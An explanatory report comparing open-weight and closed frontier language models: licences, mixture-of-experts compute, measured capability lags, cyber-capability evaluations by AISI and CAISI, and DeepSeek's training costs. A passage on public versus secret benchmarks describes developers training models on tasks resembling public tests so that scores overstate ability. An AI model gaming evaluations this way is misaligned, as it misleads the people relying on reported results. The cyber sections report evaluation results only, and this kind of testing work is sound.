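# Open and closed frontier AI models: how they compete and share efficiency techniques

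## What makes an AI model open or closed, and who builds each kind?

Large language models are programs that read and write text, and increasingly also write software and operate other programs. The most capable ones available to the public at a given date make up the frontier. Developers distribute models in two main ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models to themselves and sell access to them through a website or a paid interface, where customers send text in and get text back. These models are usually called closed. Other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, the French company Mistral and, since 1 December 2026, Amazon, publish models as files that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. These are usually called open, though the term covers several quite different arrangements.

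### What a model consists of

A language model handles text in tokens, units of about a short word. Given a series of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. To compute the probabilities, it converts the text into numbers and combines them, through many multiplications and additions, with a fixed set of numbers called weights or parameters. The weights contain everything the model has learned. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) identifies them as the most important component for governance.

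The weights start out as random numbers, and training gives them useful values. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The model predicts each token, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a much smaller, hand-picked set of examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them (for instance, by testing whether code runs), and the training program makes the successful attempts more likely.

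Running the finished model is called inference. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, although the model can still adapt to the text it is given. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues see a growing role for this kind of learning in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A developer pays for training once per model, but somebody pays for inference on every token for as long as the model is in use.

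Developers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of weights that work on each token and D the number of tokens in the training text. Each weight costs about two operations (one multiplication, one addition) when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to change it.

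N used to count all of a model's weights, but it doesn't for most of the large models in this report, because their developers use a design called mixture of experts. They split much of each layer of the network into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and add a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. Amazon's Ergo has 256 experts in each layer, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. The router picks eight of them for each token, and a ninth, shared expert works on every token. Only 55 billion of Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters are active for any one token. Mistral Large 4 uses four of 128 experts plus a shared one, and about 52 billion of its roughly 1.05 trillion parameters are active. The active share is about 5% in both models, somewhat more than the ratio of experts would suggest, because other parts of the network work on every token.

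Suppose a developer trained a model the same size as Ergo on 30 trillion tokens, an invented but realistic figure. With 55 billion active parameters, the formula gives 6 × 55 billion × 30 trillion, or about 10²⁵ FLOP. If every token had to pass through all 1.1 trillion parameters, training would take twenty times as much compute.

The design does not save memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token and so all the weights must be in memory. Ergo's weights take up about 550 gigabytes even in Amazon's version, which stores each weight in only four bits. According to Mint, running that version requires at least four of NVIDIA's GB300 data-centre chips. The full-precision version needs sixteen. Few people have the hardware to run such a model, although anyone may download it.

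### Degrees of openness

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, is a current example. Besides a language model, the hidden procedure may include filters, web search and a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the provider places before the user's text. The provider can change any of these parts. The paper cites a test of whether models could tell if a number is prime, in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by as much as 60% between the versions OpenAI offered in March 2023 and those it offered that June. OpenAI has since withdrawn those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can rerun the test on them.

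At the next level of openness, the developer publishes the model's weights. Michaelov and colleagues count a model as open-weight if its developer also supplies the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run it. Amazon's Ergo fits this definition. Users can keep a copy that never changes, inspect its internals and retrain it on private data. They cannot rebuild it from scratch, because Amazon has released neither the training data nor the training code, according to International Business Times Australia's *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026).

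Some developers also publish their methods. DeepSeek releases the weights of its models, including V4, with technical reports on how it designed and trained each model, but it does not release the training data. Other laboratories can copy the methods in these reports, so this degree of openness matters a good deal for the spread of techniques.

Developers of the most open models publish weights, data and code together. The best-known examples are the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. This report uses "open-source" only for such models, which is the strict sense long used by scientists and programmers. Much of the press applies the term to any model with downloadable weights, and Özcan and colleagues object that this overstates how transparent the release is. Michaelov and colleagues find that weights are enough to measure soundly what a model does or to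 compare two models. To explain why a model behaves as it does, researchers sometimes need the data or training code as well.

Some products are hard to classify as open or closed. Mistral sold its Medium 3 as a proprietary model in May 2025, but customers could install it on their own machines if they had at least four GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation (Willison, 2025). Openness is therefore better judged by whether the general public can get a model's weights than by where the model runs.

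### What a licence can still forbid

The rights to use a model's published weights depend on the licence that comes with them, and tianpan.co's *Open-Weight Licenses Are a Compliance Minefield Your Team Hasn't Mapped* (2026) identifies at least four families of licence among current open-weight models.

The simplest licence is the MIT licence, a few short paragraphs that programmers have used for decades. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, redistribute and sell the material, provided that copies keep the copyright and permission notice. tianpan.co lists DeepSeek V4 among the models released under either MIT or Apache 2.0, a similar licence that adds terms on patents. DeepSeek usually chooses MIT. Either licence would let a rival charge for access to DeepSeek V4 without paying DeepSeek.

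Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026 under the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified MIT licence. Users may retrain the model and build commercial products on it, but a company that wants to offer the model itself as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports this condition from the model card (the documentation that accompanies the files), and menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* also describes it.

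The phrase "modified MIT" has no fixed meaning, even at Mistral. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which came with an earlier model, starts with the standard MIT grant of rights but excludes any company whose worldwide revenue exceeds $20 million a month, along with its employees. An engineer at a large bank therefore may not use the model at all, while a small start-up may sell access to it worldwide. The terms for Large 4 are nearly the opposite.

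Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo. Organisations may run, modify and redistribute the model without charge, subject to an acceptable use policy that lists prohibited uses, according to Gillin's *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (2026). The commercial limit is narrower than either of Mistral's. International Business Times Australia reports that a company needs a separate deal with Amazon only if it sells access to AI models as a service and its group earns more than $20 million a year. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) describes the clause as awkward because Amazon markets Ergo as the American alternative to Chinese models, some of which carry no such condition.

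Three imaginary companies make the differences easier to see.

| Licence | Bank with $1 billion a year in revenue, internal use | Start-up with $5 million a year, sells hosted access | Cloud company with $1 billion a year, sells hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 (DeepSeek V4) | free | free | free |
| Mistral's 2025 modified MIT | no rights | free | no rights |
| Mistral Large 4 | free | separate licence | separate licence |
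| Amazon Ergo | free | free | separate licence |

Two of the restrictions, Large 4's and Ergo's, apply to hosting companies, which would otherwise compete with the maker's own paid service. Other licences are stricter, such as the non-production licence Mistral uses for some of its models. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, nobody may supply those models commercially without a further agreement, whatever their revenue. Some licences require little, such as NVIDIA's, under which recipients of its open models must get a copy of the agreement and an attribution notice.

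Licence terms may not stop a determined user. Özcan and colleagues point to Meta, whose licence explicitly banned military use but whose models were allegedly used in Chinese military work. A developer cannot recall weights after release, and a downloaded model runs equally well for someone who ignores the terms. The terms mainly constrain companies with lawyers and something to lose, including most large hosting firms.

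It is also unclear whether these licences suit models. The Linux Foundation, which supports shared software projects, argues in *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) that MIT and Apache 2.0 were not designed for them. It worked with Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft to write OpenMDW specifically for models, data and weights. Seventeen months later, Amazon released Ergo under a licence of its own.

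### Who builds which kind

As of December 2026, the best-known developers of closed models are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google (which makes Gemini). The current closed models in the tables that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo all come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Several Chinese companies normally release their models' weights, including DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and Xiaomi (MiMo). Among Western companies, Meta, Mistral, Amazon and NVIDIA release the weights of large models. Non-profits and universities are the smallest group by budget. The best known are the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, which publish far more about each model than the companies do.

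Many of these firms release both open and closed models, so it is often more accurate to describe individual releases as open or closed than whole companies. Amazon sells its Nova models only through its own cloud service and gives Ergo away. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2 more than five years earlier, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models*. Google publishes the Gemma models alongside the closed Gemini. Mistral has sold Medium 3 and given away Large 4. Meta became known for open weights with the Llama series, then launched Muse Spark as a closed model, and now also has Muse Spark Open. Alibaba has kept some of its largest Qwen models on its own cloud.

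Large, well-funded companies build some of the strongest open models. The two that lead the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo, come from Moonshot and Amazon. Amazon had a net income of $20.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Mistral, which also builds open models, raised €3 billion in September at a valuation above €21 billion. These companies run large training jobs, much as OpenAI does, but release the resulting model files. The "rapid community innovation" that Gillin credits with narrowing the gap between open and proprietary models is therefore not only the work of volunteers.

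AI companies compete with one another, and some of them publish their weights for commercial reasons. Meanwhile, universities, non-profits and loose communities of developers try to do useful work with a tiny fraction of the money, often by building on weights that the companies have released. These communities are large. Özcan and colleagues count more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in July 2025. Even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times the size of others. A claim that "open models" have caught up or fallen behind may therefore be true of Moonshot's models but false of a university laboratory's.

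## How far behind closed models are open-weight models?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model had a score on a broad mix of tests that a closed model had first reached three months earlier. The lag is longer on tests whose questions developers cannot see in advance, at eight to ten months in one comparison. Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from how people compute the lag and which tests they choose.

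### How to compute a lag

The usual method compares dates. Take an open-weight model, note its score, and find the first closed model that scored as high. Suppose the open-weight model has score s and its weights appear on date D, and let T(s) be the earliest date on which any publicly available closed model scored s or more. Then

lag at release = D − T(s)

Sebastian Raschka, who writes books about language models, measured the lag at release for the major releases since May 2024 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. He reports that its score of 337 put it level with Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

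Raschka puts the same model's lag at 93 days as of 3 December. The lag had grown because nobody had released a better open-weight model in the 29 days since its release. The open-weight leader's lag grows by one day per day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. If the lag at release is L and the next leader arrives after N days, the average lag over those N days is L + N/2. With a lag of 64 days at release and a hypothetical wait of 100 days, the average is 114 days, so "two months behind" and "almost four months behind" can both be fair descriptions of the same model.

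Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind closed models when it was released on 1 December. Its score of 323 matched that of Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. Ergo is the strongest American open-weight model on this measure, and it trails the Chinese leader by about three months. Among earlier releases, Raschka finds lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3.

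The measured gap also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a paid service on 16 July 2026 and said it would release the weights at the end of the month. Raschka uses the date the weights became public, which makes the gap about two weeks longer than it was for customers willing to use Moonshot's service.

### Putting models from different years on one scale

The method needs scores that are comparable between 2024 and 2026, but a single test rarely stays useful that long. Once every good model gets nearly full marks, the test can no longer separate them.

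Raschka uses the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis estimates with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method uses data on which models solved which questions to estimate together how hard each question is and how able each model is. Analysts can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368, against 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo.

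The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses the same approach on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A lead of Δ points therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(Δ/400). For example, a model that solves half of a set of tasks has odds of one to one, and a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one and solves about 91% of them.

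The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, it found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since January 2023. In May 2026, it found that the gap since January had averaged four months, or 8 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

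The points have no natural unit. Epoch AI notes that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task that a model can complete, as measured by the testing group METR. Epoch doesn't claim that this still holds, but if it did, an 8-point lead would mean that closed models could handle tasks about three times as long.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch's table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score with 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so the lag was 153 days, or five months, a month longer than Epoch's average. When Kimi K2.6 was released, the best closed model in the table was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, 6.1 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 and widened the gap to 7.8 points, though the lag in days hardly changed.

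Averages over many releases are more reliable than the lag of a single model like this one. Epoch's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, its closest match would be GPT-5, from August 2025, and the lag would exceed eight months. At the top, it would have beaten every closed model then on sale. Part of the error probably affects all models alike, since their intervals stretch upward in a similar way, so the uncertainty about the lag is smaller than this range implies.

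### Why score gaps jump around

Artificial Analysis is better known for its Intelligence Index, currently a weighted average of nine tests. The index is useful for comparing models released around the same time but poor for measuring trends.

On 17 June 2026, the best open-weight model on this index was Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 51, while Claude Fable 5 led with 60. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 at 57, three points behind Fable 5. By 6 August, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 63. The gap went from nine points to three and back up to about six in seven weeks, so its size at any given time depends mostly on who released a model last.

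The index itself also changes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions since January 2026, each with different tests, weights or grading. The effect on individual models can be large. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (30 April 2026) showed Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro sharing the open-weight lead at 54, six points behind GPT-5.5. After the firm moved to version 4.1 in June, GLM-5.2 took the open-weight lead with 51, so Kimi K2.6's score must have fallen by about three points even though the model had not changed. Comparing the two leading scores directly would wrongly suggest that open-weight models got worse that spring.

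Version 5 makes the problem harder to avoid because Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models on it, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress. Globaia switched its own long-run chart to Epoch's index. Artificial Analysis now uses the Progress Index for its chart of open-weight and proprietary models over time.

Another way around the problem is to apply one version to every model, old and new. A developer who publishes as yaroslavvb did this with version 4.1 in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), keeping only the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that beat every open-weight model before them. The gap was widest in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind, and narrowest in April 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. The early comparisons are less reliable because version 4.1 consists of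 tests hard enough for 2026. Models from 2023 score close to nothing on them, so their order is mostly noise.

### Public tests and secret ones

All these indexes have drawn on tests whose questions anyone can download, which makes the tests easier to check but also easier to train for. The questions can end up in a model's training text, and developers can train models on similar tasks without strictly cheating. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that a developer can build many reinforcement learning tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark.

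If open-weight developers do more of this than closed ones, their models should look worse on tests with secret questions. A comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks, made after DeepSeek V4 came out in April 2026, found this pattern. For each benchmark, it recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model crossed each of a series of score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Based on about 110 such crossings, the comparison put open-weight models four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

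The result has several weaknesses. Few benchmarks include every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 had to judge whether the first recorded crossing was actually the first. The researchers overruled it in several cases, always to include more data. The private benchmarks also weren't entirely private. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and testers had sent the ARC-AGI puzzles through companies' paid interfaces. Both would help closed models and so exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret also tend to run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse.

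CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) separately supports the same pattern, and it avoids the hosting problem because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 stood between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI tested the model on PortBench, its own unpublished test, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in Z.ai's claim.

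| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | public | 98.6% | 100.0% | 97.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | public | 91.4% | 95.5% | 90.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | public | 75.3% | 81.0% | 87.1% |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | not public | 41.7% | 78.0% | 60.7% |

Training for the test does not explain the whole difference. Models score so close to the maximum on the mathematics and science tests that these tests would hide a real gap even if no model had trained on them. SWE-bench Verified is a fairer comparison with PortBench because both concern software. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. PortBench may also reward long, independent work, where closed models have a bigger lead. The CAISI result suggests that public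 tests make GLM-5.2 look stronger than it is, but does not show by how much.

In response to the worry about gaming, Artificial Analysis (2026) added private test sets to its Intelligence Index in September 2026 and gave held-out tests more weight. In version 5.0.1, one test of business software, worth 5% of the index, uses 657 tasks that outsiders cannot see, and a larger test of office work, worth 15%, also has a private set. Practising on published questions should therefore do less to shrink the gap on this version. Raschka's lags come from the Progress Index, which pools results across the firm's evaluations, so they may somewhat understate how far behind open-weight models are.

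Developers of open-weight models sometimes estimate a larger gap than outsiders do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's own report, estimates that the model trails the frontier by about 3 to 6 months, because it beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but falls slightly behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb had put V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind. In DeepSeek's private test of agent work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, so it trailed by at least five months on that test.

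Tests of unusual skills also tend to show long lags. Epoch AI built a benchmark that tests reasoning about IKEA assembly, using 60 photographs of three furniture builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months, according to Epoch AI's findings page *Open-weight models*.

### The lag in cyber capability

Governments have focused most on hacking ability, because the lag there is roughly how long defenders have before attackers can use a model that hacks as well as today's best closed models but has no safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of this lag in July 2026.

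The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher, with five attempts per task. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

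In the second kind of test, the model had to attack a simulated company network on its own. One network has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it knows how to break in.

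Across the tests, open-weight models lag closed models by four to seven months. AISI's earlier internal tests, which covered models released between January and September 2025, found a lag of six to ten months. The institute thinks its set-up slightly underrates open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and also found that it matched Opus 4.6 on cyber capabilities. By then, closed models were well ahead. On ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, GPT-5.5 40.7 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2. AISI warns that the speed at which open-weight models matched February's closed models is weak evidence of how soon they will match GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded.

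Every backward-looking lag has this limit. The lag is calculated from closed models that open-weight models have already matched, so it can't measure how far they trail a closed model that none of them has matched. If Mythos Preview stays unmatched for a year, the published lag will show that only when an open-weight model matches it.

Epoch's newest figure, from October 2026, puts a later model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. The lag is at the long end of AISI's range, but the two organizations used different tests, so the figures don't show that the lag grew between July and October.

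GLM-5.2 best shows how much the measured lag depends on the choice of test, because so many people tested it. The table shows its lag at release in June 2026.

| Who judged | Tests | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, its maker | coding benchmarks | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index 4.1 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
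| CAISI | cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | cyber, software, science and mathematics combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

### Closed models that have not come out yet

All these lags are counted from the day a closed model went on sale, but its developer had it earlier. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. Cloutier and colleagues write that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 a full 218 days before releasing it. They also assume that Anthropic finished its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the public got Fable.

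Adding 114 days to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 would give almost six months, which overstates the distance between the labs because Moonshot also needs time between the end of training and release. A company choosing a model today cares about the lag between public releases. That lag probably understates how far ahead OpenAI or Anthropic is in research, but nobody outside the labs can say by how much.

### Is the gap closing?

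Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest case that the gap is shrinking. They divide the history into eras of early scaling (2022 to 2024), reasoning (2024 to 2025) and agents (since 2025), rather than treating it as one long trend. Because developers move on from a benchmark once scores are nearly perfect, each era has its own benchmarks. They set the best score in each era to 100 and average across the benchmarks. In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 scored 39.9, and open-weight models did not close that gap until July 2024. In the second, an updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview appeared. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era, and attribute this to reverse engineering and distillation, which means training on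 another model's outputs.

Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and 6 months is about 70% of 8.5, not half. Cloutier and colleagues also measure how long open-weight models take to match the model that opened each era, which is different from the lag behind the frontier. Closed developers keep releasing models in the meantime, with OpenAI and Anthropic together averaging one every 51 days in the agent era. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Cloutier and colleagues also caution that they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 beats it on their composite score.

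In the 17-benchmark comparison, by contrast, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. yaroslavvb finds that the gap peaked in December 2024 and was much smaller afterwards. These results conflict less than they seem to, because their starting points are only a month apart and R1 came out in between. The gap has shrunk compared with just before R1 but grown compared with R1's release, which was an unusually good month for open weights.

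Epoch's average lag rose from three months to four, but one average covers almost three years and the other five months, so the one-month rise is weak evidence that the gap is widening. Raschka's release-day lags (71, 130, 95, 64 and 175 days, in order of release) show no trend. Only in the cyber measurements did one tester, using similar methods, find a clear narrowing, from 2025 to mid-2026. Those measurements end before any open-weight model had a chance to match the jumps of April 2026.

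The lag between open-weight and closed models has probably been roughly steady since mid-2024. The strongest open-weight releases have mostly been two to six months behind on broad tests, and further behind on secret or unfamiliar tests, often by seven months or more. Closed models improved a great deal over that period, so a steady lag means that open-weight models improved about as fast.

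## How much computing power does each side have, and what do published training costs leave out?

DeepSeek and its peers have kept up this pace on far smaller budgets than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The best-known evidence is DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for training DeepSeek-V3, the December 2024 model on which it built DeepSeek-R1. The figure alarmed investors in chipmakers in January 2025. It is probably accurate, but it covers only the chips that DeepSeek used for one training run.

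### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.576 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a GPU that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. It counted 2.788 million GPU-hours, one GPU-hour being one chip at work for one hour. That is all 2,048 chips running for about 57 days. It then assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek stated that its published figure covers only the official training of V3. It leaves out earlier research and the ablation experiments, in which researchers train a model without one of its components to see how much that component contributes. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* criticised the figure, then added a note that DeepSeek had stated this caveat itself and that the criticism was aimed at how the public read the figure.

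DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours for V3 can be checked with the rule of thumb for training compute, because DeepSeek published both inputs. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI calculates that, over the reported GPU-hours, the chips ran at about 23% of their theoretical maximum. That share is already unimpressive, and any unreported GPU-hours would make it lower. Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting and thought the cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses separate formulas to estimate 2.5 million GPU-hours, about 10% below DeepSeek's count.

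Training R1 added little to the cost of its base model, V3. The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 198 hours on 512 H800s for R1-Zero (a first version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone), 80 hours on the same chips for R1 itself, and 5,000 GPU-hours to create fine-tuning data. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per hour. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that this excludes the base model's cost. V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million by DeepSeek's accounting. The $294,000 also leaves out preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

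### Why rivals' costs are hard to compare

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares V3's training cost with estimates from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report: $79 million for GPT-4, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. By these estimates, V3 cost about a thirtieth as much as Llama.

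Much of that difference comes from the price per GPU-hour. Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours, according to Willison, so $170 million works out to about $5.50 per GPU-hour. At DeepSeek's $2, Llama would have cost $62 million, which is 11 times as much as V3 instead of 30 times. The table applies the same $2 to four models with known or estimated GPU-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives the hours for gpt-oss-120b, and Epoch AI estimated those for Grok 4, the 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI.

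| Model | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | 2.1 million | $4.2 million | none |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million | $5.6 million | $5.576 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | $62 million | $170 million |
| Grok 4 | 246 million | $492 million | $490 million |

The GPU-hours in the table are not exactly comparable, because the H800 has slower connections than the H100 that the American companies used. Still, the table shows that low-compute training runs are not unique to China, since OpenAI trained a small open-weight model in fewer GPU-hours than V3 took.

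Another problem with the GPT-4 comparison is that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, more than two years before V3 came out. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a capability that took $79 million of compute in 2022 would take about $5 million by late 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in the same year as V3, and Willison notes that the two scored about the same on benchmarks. Patel and colleagues put its training cost at tens of millions of dollars, so V3 was cheaper than a comparable American model, though probably by less than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests.

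Some estimates use the purchase price of the hardware instead of a rental price. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's database, which spreads the purchase price over the hardware's working life and adds energy. By that method, the cost of the most expensive run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4. These figures can't sensibly be compared with DeepSeek's $5.576 million without first converting one of them.

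### What V3 would cost a newcomer

Patel and colleagues say the $6 million headline figure is wrong, and compare it to quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product. They estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it, had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and the versions made for China. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. DeepSeek had about 150 employees and allegedly offered some candidates more than $1.3 million. One of V3's main innovations, a way of shrinking the model's memory of earlier text, took a team several months to develop.

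This shows that the $5.576 million figure is incomplete, as DeepSeek had already stated, but not that it is false. The $1.6 billion is not the cost of V3 either, because the two companies use the same chips for share trading, customer service, experiments and other models. Fifty thousand GPUs supply about 440 million GPU-hours a year, and V3 used 0.6% of that.

The relevant cost depends on what a developer already has. DeepSeek had the staff, chips and methods in late 2024, so one more run cost it about $6 million extra. A start-up with only $6 million could not have made V3. If the average employee cost DeepSeek $300,000 a year, an invented but moderate figure, the payroll alone would have been $45 million, eight times the cost of the run.

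Patel and colleagues also made a more serious accusation, that DeepSeek deliberately left the compute used out of its January 2025 paper on R1 because the true amount would show that it had more GPUs than it admitted. The numbers that DeepSeek published that September weaken this argument, since using 512 chips for less than two weeks does not require undisclosed GPUs. Before DeepSeek disclosed anything, Epoch AI had independently estimated that R1 cost about $1 million, which was three times DeepSeek's later figure but still small. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported $0.53 million for the reinforcement learning stage of its M1 model, which took three weeks on 512 H800s. Outsiders have only DeepSeek's word for R1's exact total, though.

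### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4

DeepSeek released V4-Pro, its largest model, in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model has 49 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about three times V3's compute. If DeepSeek used its chips as efficiently as it did for V3, pre-training took about 8 million H800-hours, or $16 million at $2 per hour. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, needed 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than V3. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash's base model beats V3.2's on most benchmarks.

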